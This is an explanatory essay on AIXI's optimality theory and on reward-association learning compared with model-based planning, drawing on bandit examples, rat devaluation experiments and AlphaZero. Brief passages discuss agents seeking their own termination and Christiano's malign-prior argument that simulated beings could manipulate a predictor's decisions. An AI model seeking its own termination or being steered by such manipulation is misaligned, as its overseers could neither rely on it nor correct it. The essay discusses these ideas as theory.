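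Unbounded utility functions cause a different problem. Under some further assumptions, an agent with one cannot assign an expected utility to any policy, as de Blanc (2009) showed in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ) but can describe an outcome whose utility is far greater than 2^ℓ, so longer programs can contribute more and more to the average, which then never settles on a value. When there are finitely many actions and percepts, requiring the utility function to be continuous also rules out this problem, because every continuous utility function is then bounded.

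The agent must also assign a utility to histories that stop, since some of its programs write a few percepts and then nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward has weight 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. If the end of the interaction means no further reward, always taking the first action has an expected value of 1 and always taking the second has an expected value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the first.

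The choice reverses if the agent treats the missing half of the probability as ignorance about what comes next and assumes the worst. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step, and always taking the second action has a value of 4/3. AIXI's usual definition corresponds to assigning zero reward to every step after a history stops. The two treatments agree when zero is the lowest possible reward. But if every reward is negative, zero is the best possible outcome, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on agents that would seek their own termination for this reason.

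### How the horizon and discount change behaviour

The horizon is part of the agent's objective, and the mixture does not determine how long it should be. *From AGI to ASI* notes that no discounting scheme is uniquely correct for tasks with no fixed length, so the designer has to choose one.

In the two-lever world, a constant discount has the same effect on exploration as a particular horizon. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, the weights of all future steps, starting at 1, add up to 1/(1 − γ). The agent tries the risky lever in the same cases as an agent with that many pulls left. A discount of 0.9 therefore corresponds to ten pulls and a threshold of 1/11. If G has a weight of 1/3, the levers tie at γ = 0.5, which corresponds to two pulls, and the agent explores only if γ is higher.

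A longer horizon also makes an agent willing to work longer before it collects any reward. Suppose that s days of work in a row earn s² days of holiday, and that only holidays give reward. An agent with 110 days works for 10 and then takes 100 off. With 10,100 days, it works for 100 before its first day off. As the horizon goes to infinity, so does the working period, and in the limit the agent never takes a holiday.

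The agent's choices also depend on whether the last step it considers stays fixed or moves ahead with it. With the button that pays 1 − 1/t, an agent whose last step is fixed at m waits until step m and collects 1 − 1/m. An agent that always looks ten steps ahead also plans to press the button at the last step it can see. But at each new step it can see one step further, so it postpones the press again and never presses the button.

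A constant discount avoids this inconsistency because the relative weights of any two future steps stay the same as time passes. With γ = 0.9, the agent plans from the start to press at step 4, and it still chooses to press when it reaches that step.

Other discounts make the agent more patient as it ages. If the reward at step t has a weight of 1/t², about half of the remaining weight at any time lies within the next t steps, so the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 1/20 on world G. Under a constant discount of 0.9, it would never explore, because 1/20 is below the threshold of 1/11. Under the 1/t² discount, it pulls the safe lever 36 times and then tries the risky one, even though its beliefs have not changed.

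## In what sense AIXI is optimal

An agent with a constant discount of 0.9 and a weight of 1/20 on world G follows AIXI's rule but never tries the risky lever. If the true world is G, the agent collects only half the available reward for as long as it runs, and it is not obvious what it would mean to call the agent optimal. Researchers have proposed several definitions of optimality, but the ones AIXI meets in every computable world either depend on its own prior or are met by every policy.

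Let V(π, ν, h) be the expected return of policy π in environment ν after history h, divided by the largest return still possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V does too. Let V*(ν, h) be the highest value any policy reaches in ν after h. We omit h when nothing has happened yet. The most demanding definition of optimality requires V(π, μ, h) = V*(μ, h) whatever the true environment μ is. No agent can satisfy it, because an agent has to learn which environment it is in.

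### Optimality relative to a prior

A policy π is *Bayes-optimal* for a mixture ξ if V(π, ξ, h) = V*(ξ, h) for every history h, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's beliefs. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises expected return in ξ, so it is Bayes-optimal by definition.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that looks more independent. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy by its average value over all of them:

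Υ(π) = Σᵥ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

The ranking depends on the weights. Over ten pulls in the two-lever world, always pulling the safe lever scores 0.5. Trying the risky lever once and then staying with the better lever scores about 0.63 if G has a weight of 1/3, but about 0.48 if G has a weight of 1/20.

The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the environments, so a policy's Legg–Hutter score Υ(π) equals V(π, ξ) if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. AIXI is defined as the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ, so under that prior it has the highest score by definition.

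AIXI can score close to zero if the measure uses a different prior from AIXI's own, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any version of AIXI, some environment gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other. A universal prior can put 99.9 percent of its weight on this environment and spread the rest over the others. Under that prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some universal prior puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

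### Pareto optimality

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. This definition uses no weights, and Hutter proved that AIXI satisfies it.

In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality does rule out some policies. Suppose the class contains only G and H. Over ten pulls, always pulling the risky lever returns 10 in G and 0 in H. Trying it once and then keeping the better lever returns 10 in G and 4.5 in H, so always pulling the risky lever is not Pareto optimal in this class.

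The stubborn policy becomes Pareto optimal once the class includes every computable environment. The two policies first differ after the history "risky, 0", when the stubborn policy pulls the risky lever again and its rival switches to the safe one. The larger class includes an environment that gives 0 on the first pull, then 1 forever if the second pull is risky and 0 forever if it is safe. The stubborn policy collects 9 there and its rival collects nothing, so the rival no longer does at least as well in every environment.

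Leike and Hutter use the same construction to compare any two policies. They find a history after which the two act differently, and define a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history and then rewards only the first policy's action. This environment is computable, because a program that simulates it only has to store one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from an agent that acts at random.

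### Learning to act optimally

A more useful standard allows for early mistakes and asks whether the agent eventually acts as well as an informed one. A policy π is *asymptotically optimal* in a class if, for every μ in the class,

V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h that π produces in μ grows longer. If the gap goes to zero with probability 1, the policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal. If only the gap's average over the steps so far does so, the policy is *weakly* asymptotically optimal. Optimality *in mean* requires the expected gap to go to zero.

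Bayesian agents meet the strong version in some restricted classes of environments, by Hutter's self-optimising theorem. If, whatever has happened so far, there are policies whose value approaches the optimum in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over the class is strongly asymptotically optimal in it. Averaged over the mixture, the Bayesian agent's shortfall from the optimal value is no larger than that of those policies, so it also goes to zero. The true environment's weight in the mixture does not vanish, so the shortfall there must go to zero as well.

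Leike reports in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem caused a lot of confusion because its original statement was not explicit about which histories it covers. One class that qualifies is worlds with finitely many states where the agent always finds its way back to every state, provided its effective horizon keeps growing. At any time, a policy could ignore the past and explore the whole world again, which takes a fixed number of steps and therefore a shrinking share of the horizon. Similarly, in the two-lever world, a growing horizon eventually lowers the threshold for trying the risky lever below any starting weight on G.

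Growing horizons no longer help if a mistake can be permanent. In a trap world T, which replaces H here, the safe lever gives a reward of 0.5 until the agent first pulls the risky lever. That pull and every later pull of either lever give 0. If G has a weight of 1/3 and m pulls are left, the risky lever has an expected return of m/3, since it gives m in G and 0 in T. The safe lever has a return of m/2. Both returns grow in proportion to m, so the safe lever is better at every horizon, and waiting does not change this.

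An agent that follows AIXI's rule with these two worlds in its mixture never tries the risky lever. Safe pulls leave the weight of G at 1/3 forever. If the true world is G, the agent's value stays at 0.5, while the optimal value is 1.

An agent that gave G a weight above 1/2 would have pulled the lever, but no choice of prior makes AIXI weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Hutter conjectured in his book that AIXI with its universal prior had this property. Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010, and Leike gives a version of the proof that covers every prior.

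The proof uses a deterministic world μ in which one action always gives reward 1/2, and the other leads through a run of zeros that takes up nearly the whole effective horizon. Suppose the agent never stopped exploring the second action. At the start of each attempt, its true value would be close to 0. Its own estimate would also be close to 0, because AIXI's estimates of its own policy's value converge to the true value. But the agent's weight on μ never falls below w(μ), and in μ it could get 1/2 by always taking the first action. Its estimate therefore can't fall below w(μ)/2, which is a contradiction. So the agent stops exploring at some time t₀.

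Another computable environment behaves exactly like μ until t₀ and then starts to give a reward of 1 forever at the end of the path. The agent never discovers this change, and its gap stays at 1/2. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

Changing how the agent plans would not solve the whole problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, for any reasonable discount. An agent has to keep exploring because the world may change after it stops, and each attempt may have to last a whole effective horizon before it reveals anything. In a world where exploration is useless, the agent loses a fixed share of the remaining value with every attempt. *A Model-Free Universal AI* states that, for any margin below 1/4, every deterministic policy has some environment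 in which its shortfall from the optimal value repeatedly exceeds that margin, however long it runs. Weakly asymptotically optimal deterministic policies do exist for some discounts, including constant ones, but Lattimore and Hutter showed that none of them is computable.

### How a universal prior can fix behaviour

Orseau's agent explores for a while and then stops. Leike and Hutter showed that a universal prior can stop AIXI from exploring at all and make it follow almost any computable policy chosen in advance. They call such a prior *dogmatic*.

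Let π be the chosen policy and ε a small number, say 1/1000. Leike's thesis builds the prior in three steps:

1. For every environment ν on AIXI's list, define a copy that behaves exactly like ν as long as the agent follows π. From the first time the agent does anything else, the copy gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. Move all but a thousandth of ν's weight to its copy.
3. Let AIXI plan with the new weights.

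While the agent follows π, each environment and its copy predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never moves weight from one to the other. If the agent departs from π, only the originals can give it any reward. Together they have a thousandth of the weight, so the expected value of departing is at most 1/1000. AIXI therefore keeps to π as long as π has an expected value above 1/1000 under the old mixture.

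If π is "always pull the safe lever", the copies of G and H are both the trap world T, and the construction gives T a weight of 0.999. The agent compares a guaranteed reward of 0.5 for the safe lever with an expected reward of at most 0.001 for deviating, so it pulls the safe lever forever, even though its mixture still includes G and H.

This change of universal machine does little harm to Solomonoff's predictor. No environment's weight falls by more than a factor of 1,000, so by dominance the limit on wrong guesses in a deterministic world rises by at most ten. The predictor receives the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it gets evidence of its mistakes. The change can ruin AIXI because its mistaken belief keeps it from taking the action that would test that belief.

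Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is enough for a dogmatic prior to keep AIXI following it. AIXI would then do worse than an agent that guesses by tossing a coin. With a horizon of one step, AIXI would do well, because it would ignore any later punishment for deviating from the policy.

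The *indifference* prior applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. On its universal machine, every program starts with m extra bits, and each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action at that step or the opposite one. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so in the two-lever world each lever is equally likely to work as either. Every policy therefore has the same expected return, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on its rule for breaking ties.

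Excluding such machines as unnatural would require a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and nobody has one. One proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and a reference machine in both directions. A dogmatic machine for a simple policy could pass that test. With ε at 1/1000, it needs only ten extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the program that translates in the other direction mainly has to describe the reference machine and the policy. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine should be the reference.

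### Thompson sampling and irreversible mistakes

Adding exploration to the Bayesian agent restores asymptotic optimality, and Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as one way to add it. A Thompson sampler draws an environment at random, in proportion to its current weight, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. Leike et al. proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that the sampler's expected gap goes to zero in every environment on the list.

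Their result is plausible because the environments the agent might draw fall into three kinds. Some have a best policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one does no harm. Others overestimate the reward available in the true environment, and they lose weight when the agent acts on them and earns less than they predicted. The rest underestimate it. Acting on these may teach the agent nothing, but they lose weight whenever the agent draws a better environment and earns more than they predicted. The true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent continues to make good draws.

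The agent acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely, which lets it avoid AIXI's problem in world G but gets it into trouble in world T. If it assigns G a probability of 1/3, it pulls the risky lever as soon as it draws G. The chance that it hasn't pulled the lever after ten draws is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent, and in the long run it is certain to do so.

| Agent | Long-run reward per step in G | Long-run reward per step in T | Average, with G at 1/3 | Asymptotically optimal? |
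|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Only in T |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | In both |
| An agent that knows its world | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 | In both |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in T because the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. Once neither lever will ever give reward again, every policy has value 0, so the agent is no worse than the best policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same point about traps in general. But AIXI's rule has higher expected reward under the weights both agents started with.

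The loss would count toward an agent's *regret*, which is the expected reward it gives up, from the first step on, compared with the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero if the discount meets some mild conditions and the environment is recoverable, which roughly means that an agent can make up for any bad start by acting well later. Without recoverability, no agent can guarantee this. For example, if one of two levers leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, every policy has high regret in at least one of the two possible arrangements.

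Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when no action does permanent harm. In an example of Leike's, the agent knows that one arm of a bandit gives a reward slightly below 1, and that exactly one of the other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. With 1,000 other arms, 1,000 pulls and a known arm that gives 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and loses 10 points compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and loses about 500.

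Other exploring agents face the same choice about traps. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes several variants of AIXI, including BayesExp, which starts a burst of exploration whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must take actions it believes to be very harmful or dangerous. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that explores at random, with a higher probability the more it expects to learn. This agent achieves even strong asymptotic optimality if its horizon is bounded, which is possible because the 2011 limit applies only to deterministic policies. But an agent can't rule out that a trap hides a large reward unless it enters the trap, so in a class of environments with traps, it either falls into one or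 fails to be asymptotically optimal.

### Whether refusing to explore is a fault

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on utility functions, does not regard the results on bad priors as a defect of AIXI. He thinks it is reasonable for an agent to decline an experiment that it expects to do more harm than good, and he doubts that any general agent could do better. On this view, the results show that a universal prior does not express pure ignorance. The choice of machine encodes some knowledge about the world, just as a concept may be simple in one language and complicated in another.

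This defence is convincing for the trap world with G at 1/3. Someone who believes that a lever has a two-in-three chance of ruining everything should leave it alone, and pulling it for the sake of a long-run guarantee seems reckless. The defence is less convincing for the dogmatic prior, whose weight on T reflects no knowledge of the levers. AIXI follows its prior whether or not the prior is well founded, so the defence works only if whoever chose the prior had reasons for it.

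Wyeth adds that people can correct the agent's beliefs by giving it a suitable history. Even the dogmatic agent would respond to this. If the history contains one risky pull that gave a reward of 1, Bayes' rule removes every copy that predicted 0, which together held 99.9 percent of the starting weight. But somebody else has to make that pull, and they suffer the consequences if the world is T.

Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior may be worse than arbitrary. The sceptical *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces his argument to a 2016 blog post. The universal prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have considerable weight. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and work out that agents elsewhere predict with the universal prior. They could then produce outputs that match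 an agent's observations until an important decision, then differ in order to influence that decision. The limit on AIXI's total mistakes does not rule this out, because it does not restrict when the mistakes occur.

Wyeth first argued that giving such a simulation serious weight in a prior is sound reasoning, so we should take the simulation seriously too and not call it an attack. Wyeth partly changed position in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (April 2025), and now finds the argument plausible but considers it a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

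Several obstacles remain. For instance, the simulated civilisations would have to push predictions in the same direction, and an agent can learn from promises they break. In the comments on the post, Wyeth observes that threats may stay credible for longer than promises, since an agent that gives in never finds out whether the threat was real. The dogmatic prior works for the same reason. Nobody has turned Christiano's argument into a theorem, so it has much less support than Leike and Hutter's results.

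### AIXI as a reference model

Hutter suggested in 2003 that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Theorems comparing it with the informed agent AIμ would then measure how much harder it is to act without knowing the environment, rather than test AIXI's optimality. He already knew that no universal agent could be self-optimising in general. The later results are consistent with this reading, but under it "optimal" describes how well the agent uses its beliefs. Leike and Hutter accordingly call AIXI a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal machine, but allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

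*From AGI to ASI*, by Hutter, Legg, Orseau, Wyeth and ten colleagues, describes Universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. "Well understood" is fair, since researchers have proved where the model fails as well as where it succeeds. But AIXI is an endpoint only relative to a chosen prior. The prior depends on a universal machine, and a different machine would give a different Legg–Hutter ranking of policies, with a different AIXI at the top. A forecast that increasingly capable systems will resemble AIXI should therefore specify a prior or rely only on features that every version of AIXI shares, such as choosing actions by their predicted returns.

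## Learning by association with reward

AIXI pulls the risky lever when it predicts a higher return from doing so. A much simpler learner could pull the lever just because the last pull was rewarded. Such a learner works by *reward association*, in which each reward directly changes the strength or stored value of the actions that came before it. The learner needs no hypothesis about why the reward arrived. Psychologists described this process in animals decades before computer scientists turned it into update rules.

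### The law of effect

In *Animal Intelligence*, the psychologist Thorndike (1911) held that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and the response an animal has just made to it, which makes that response more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. He called this the law of effect.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Such a state need not be good for the animal, and his examples for humans include overeating and drunkenness. The law of effect can therefore produce harmful habits as well as useful ones.

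The timing of the reward matters too. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He expected a cat to learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never to learn in the last.

Thorndike added a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens a response, and claimed that the two laws account for all learning. He denied that the idea of an act's result can by itself produce the act. If he was right, no animal is a consequentialist agent. On his account, a cat turns the button because turning it has led to food before, not because it foresees the food.

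### Stored values and Q-learning

To turn the law of effect into a program, one needs a number for the reward to change. It can be a stored value Q(a) for each action a, which estimates the reward that follows. After taking the action and receiving reward r, the learner applies the rule

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [ r − Q(a) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward. The term in brackets is the prediction error. A reward of 0.5 raises a value of 0.2, lowers a value of 0.8 and leaves a value of 0.5 unchanged, so learning here depends on the error, not on the reward alone.

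A *greedy* learner in the two-lever world always pulls the lever with the higher stored value. If both values start at 0 and the learner happens to pull the safe lever first, a learning rate of 0.1 raises that lever's value to 0.05. The risky lever's value is still 0, so the learner keeps pulling the safe lever forever, even in world G.

AIXI can also stay with the safe lever forever, but only if it gives G too little weight to justify switching, given the number of pulls left. The greedy learner considers neither factor, so it would stay with the safe lever even if it had a million pulls left and every reason to believe that it was in G.

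Designers usually deal with this by adding exploration. For example, the learner can pull a random lever one time in ten, so that it tries the risky lever about once in 20 pulls. Once the safe lever's value has settled near 0.5, it takes seven rewards for the risky lever's value to overtake it, or 140 pulls on average. An agent with only G and H in its mixture would know the answer after one pull.

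Another method is to start both values at 1. The first safe pull then lowers that lever's value to 0.95, and the learner tries the risky lever. It stays with the risky lever if it is in G, but if it is in H, it keeps returning to that lever until seven pulls have lowered its value below 0.5. The learner in H therefore loses 3.5 points compared with always pulling the safe lever, while an agent that tests once and draws the right conclusion loses half a point.

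The levers pay immediately, but in many tasks reward arrives several steps after the action that earned it. *Temporal-difference learning* handles the delay by using the stored value of the next state as a stand-in for all the reward still to come. A state here is whatever description of its situation the learner uses. If the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it updates the value of s by

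V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) ],

where γ is the discount. Q-learning applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

Suppose a rat has to press a lever and then enter a food tray to get a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and future rewards are not discounted. On the first successful trial, the value of entering the tray rises to 0.1. The value of pressing stays at 0 because pressing led to a state whose value was still 0. The value of pressing rises to 0.01 on the second trial and 0.028 on the third. Some versions of the method speed this up by keeping a fading record of recent states, called an eligibility trace, so that one reward can change several values at once.

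Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the stored values converge to the correct ones with probability 1 in a world with finitely many states and bounded rewards. The proof assumes that the learner stores each value separately, reduces its learning rates at a suitable pace, and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The greedy learner does not meet the last condition. In a world with traps, a learner can meet that condition only if someone keeps restarting it after its fatal mistakes.

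A greedy Q-learner and AIXI both take the action with the highest Q, but they obtain Q differently. AIXI calculates it at the moment of choice from its hypotheses about the world, whereas the Q-learner looks up a value learned from earlier rewards. That value estimates how much reward will follow but contains no information about what else will happen. Some universal agents fall between the two, since they predict returns directly, like the Q-learner, but do so by induction over programs, like AIXI.

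### REINFORCE

A learner can also do without predictions of reward altogether. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams introduced, adjusts the policy itself. In its simplest form, it stores a preference h(a) for each action and picks actions with probability

π(a) = e^h(a) / Σ_b e^h(b).

After each episode, it goes back over the actions taken and changes the policy's parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ),

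where R is the return that followed action a. The last factor, a gradient, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log-probability of the action the learner took. The return determines how far to move in that direction. In a neural network, the parameters are the network's connection weights, and a single update may change millions of them.

In the two-lever world, the parameters are the two preferences. Suppose both are 0, the step size α is 1, and the learner pulls the safe lever and receives 0.5. The gradient is 1/2 for the safe lever's preference and −1/2 for the other, so the preferences become 0.25 and −0.25. The probability of pulling the safe lever rises from 0.5 to about 0.62.

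This update is the same in both worlds, although the safe lever is the worse choice in G. The justification for REINFORCE is that its updates point in the right direction on average. Pulling the risky lever in G would raise its probability to about 73 percent, and this larger step outweighs the steps towards the safe lever if the learner pulls each lever equally often. But after five safe pulls in a row, the chance of trying the risky lever has fallen from 50 to 17 percent, although none of those pulls gave any information about it.

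In H, a risky pull brings a return of 0 and so changes nothing. Designers often subtract a *baseline* from the return, such as the average reward so far. With a baseline of 0.5, a safe pull no longer changes anything, while a risky pull starting from equal preferences raises that lever's probability to 0.62 in G and lowers it to 0.38 in H. The baseline doesn't alter the average update, but it can make learning much faster by reducing noise in the updates.

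If one lever is better, its preference can keep rising without limit, so it is not a forecast, whereas a Q-value settles at the lever's expected return.

AIXI has no counterpart to either number. The AI researcher Richard Ngo remarked that AIXI simply memorises its inputs and has no reusable parameters, and that no behaviour in it is "reinforced". Some programs in AIXI's mixture simulate learners whose behaviour does get reinforced, but AIXI uses those programs only to predict percepts. It chooses its actions by comparing expected returns.

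To an observer, AIXI may appear to learn by reinforcement. After one reward from the risky lever, it is certain of G and keeps pulling that lever, much as Thorndike's law would predict. The difference shows when the evidence favors one action and past reward favors another, as in the earlier example of a lever that gives a reward only once.

### When the risky lever runs empty

Suppose the risky lever in the two-lever world can now run empty. An agent has learned that this lever gives a reward of 1 and the safe one gives 0.5. Then a light comes on, which happens only when the risky lever is empty.

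A planner whose hypotheses link the light to the payoff switches to the safe lever before its next pull. It might have learned the link from similar lights on other machines. If it is unsure whether the light is linked to the payoff, it may test the risky lever, but one reward of 0 is enough to resolve that uncertainty.

A value learner that ignores the light has to pull the risky lever to find out that it gives no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded pull lowers the lever's value by 10%, to 0.53 after six pulls and 0.48 after seven. The greedy learner switches levers only after the seventh pull.

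REINFORCE without a baseline does even worse. Unrewarded pulls don't change its preferences, so it shifts away from the empty lever only when it happens to pull the safe one. If it starts with a 99 percent chance of pulling the risky lever and a step size of 1, it makes about 160 unrewarded pulls on average before the safe lever becomes the more likely choice.

The comparison so far is unfair, because the planner used the light and the learners did not. Suppose the value learner's state includes the light, and it stores separate values for each lever with the light on and with the light off. If it has already found the lever empty often enough with the light on, it switches as soon as the light appears. An observer who saw only this switch could not tell the learner from the planner.

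If the light is new, however, the values for the new state are all still 0, so the learner no longer has a reason to prefer either the risky lever or the safe one. The same would be true if the light meant nothing.

Many learners avoid such a complete loss by sharing numbers between similar states. Suppose the value of the risky lever is the sum of a general number, which starts at 1, and a correction for the light, which starts at 0. Each unrewarded pull with the light on lowers both numbers, so the predicted reward falls by a fifth each time and drops below 0.5 after four pulls. But the learner now values the lever at only 0.70 when the light is off, although nothing about that case has changed.

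| Agent | Unrewarded pulls before it prefers the safe lever |
|---|---|
| Planner that links the light to the payoff | 0 |
| Planner that is unsure of the link | 0 or 1 |
| Value learner that has often met the light before | 0 |
| Value learner with a shared number and a correction for the light | 4 |
| Value learner that ignores the light | 7 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline, ignoring the light | About 160 on average |

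A fair test therefore has to give the agent its new information without letting it pull the lever under the new conditions. Outcome devaluation, the test psychologists use to detect habits, does this.

### Experiments with rats

Edward Tolman, a psychologist of the generation after Thorndike, thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. As Drummond and Niv (2024) explain, his account and Thorndike's make contradictory predictions about a rat that presses a lever for food. On Tolman's account, the rat has learned that pressing leads to food, so it should press less once it no longer wants the food or pressing no longer produces it. On Thorndike's account, the rat has learned only a connection between the situation and the response, so it should keep pressing until new experience weakens that connection.

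In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the free food in the other. In a later test, when pressing gave no food, the group with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the other group. This happened whether the two foods had been presented on separate days or alternated within each session.

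General sickness or fear can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had acquired a food aversion and later tests showed the two aversions to be about equally strong. The simple update rule can't explain it either, because it changes the value of pressing only after a press, and no press had yet brought anything bad. Most researchers conclude that the rats combined what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the food, though some psychologists argue that association alone could produce the effect.

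The effect depends on the amount of training. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams devalued the food for rats that had made either 100 or 500 rewarded presses. The rats with 100 presses then pressed much less, while those with 500 pressed about as much as before. Thorndike's account therefore fits the second group fairly well, but it does not explain all learning.

Tolman based his own argument on *latent learning*, which takes place without reward and shows only later. In the earliest experiment, which Blodgett reported in 1929, one group of rats always found food at the end of a maze. Another group found none at first and showed little sign of learning, but quickly caught up once food appeared. Tolman concluded that these rats had been forming a "cognitive map" of the maze, which they could use once they had a reason to.

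A Q-learner whose values start at 0 would learn nothing from the first stage. Every reward and every stored value is 0, so the error is 0 at each step and no value changes. A learner that predicts where each turn leads can improve throughout this stage because it learns from its observations, as AIXI does.

### Why a brain might use both

Daw, Niv and Dayan explained these results by proposing that the brain has two ways to evaluate an action (*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, 2005). *Tree search*, known as the model-based approach, predicts the immediate consequence of each action, then what follows from that, and so on to the reward. *Caching*, the model-free approach, stores a single number for the long-run value of each action, as Q-learning does. When the food becomes unpleasant, the cached number stays the same,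 whereas tree search predicts that the action will lead to the unpleasant food and gives it a lower value.

In their theory, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, because a new fact about one step immediately affects the estimates for every action that leads there. Cached values change only as the update spreads backwards, as in the lever-and-tray example. But searching takes time and memory, and the brain has to take shortcuts, so the model adds some error for each further step of search and none for reading off a cached value.

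Tree search should therefore dominate early in training, and caching should take over once the animal has had enough practice. In simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food tray, control of the lever press shifted in this way. Tree search continued to control entering the tray, because that action is only one step from the reward. When the simulated rat had to learn two actions for two different foods, tree search continued to control both, because the rat had less experience with each.

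The theory also fits experiments on brain damage. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, still respond to devaluation after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation.

Daw and colleagues matched the overall pattern of the results rather than exact response rates, and the switch from search to caching in their model depends on the search error they assumed. They also describe the evidence on food-tray entries as less persuasive than the rest. The theory still makes testable predictions. For example, some actions respond to devaluation only if the animal has already tasted the devalued food. If tasting matters because it makes the search more certain, animals with a disabled caching system should respond to devaluation without it.

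On this account, the brain caches values because the full calculation requires too much computation. Kool et al. (2018) describe the same trade-off in people. Planning lets them adapt to a new goal without relearning, but it takes more time and effort than looking up a cached value. AIXI's definition places no limit on computation, so AIXI has no reason to form habits, however often it repeats an action.

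### Systems that combine search and association

Practical systems often mix the two approaches. Watkins and Dayan pointed out that a Q-learner can store past episodes and apply the update to each many times. In the lever-and-tray example, replaying one successful trial often enough would bring the value of pressing close to 1 without another press. With suitable learning rates, endless replay brings the learner's values to those a planner would calculate if it treated the recorded episodes as a complete and accurate model of the world. Such a learner might pass the devaluation test. If it records eating as a separate step and later learns that eating is unpleasant, replay can lower the value of pressing before it presses again.

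Other systems learn a model of the world from their observations and plan with it. They are consequentialist agents, but most differ from AIXI by relying on one model, or a few, instead of a mixture of every model that fits the observations. This affects how they explore. Suppose a planner gives world G a weight of 1/3 and acts as if its most probable model were true. It plans for world H and pulls the safe lever, however many pulls it has left, whereas AIXI tries the risky lever if it has three pulls left.

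Planning with a learned model can also make the model's errors more damaging. If the model greatly overestimates the reward of one of a thousand plans, a planner that compares them all will probably choose that one.

Tree search with a learned value function also combines consequentialist choice with cached values. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, makes consequentialist choices by searching ahead through possible moves, but it can't follow most lines to the end of the game. It uses a neural network to evaluate the positions where it stops. These evaluations are cached values, which the network learned from the results of earlier games.

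Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has proposed judging such systems by how much they rely on search at run time and whether that search scores its plans explicitly by reward. By this criterion, AIXI optimises reward, and so does a tree search that applies the reward directly to the outcomes it reaches, but Turner thinks AlphaZero as a whole does not.

The distinction matters when an outcome is devalued. Suppose someone changed AlphaZero's scoring so that losing counted as winning, but did not retrain the network. Near the end of a game, the search would reach final positions, so the program could start trying to lose. In the opening, it would still rely on the network's old evaluations and play to win. Rats may behave similarly, since tentative evidence suggests that their actions closest to the food remain the most sensitive to its value.

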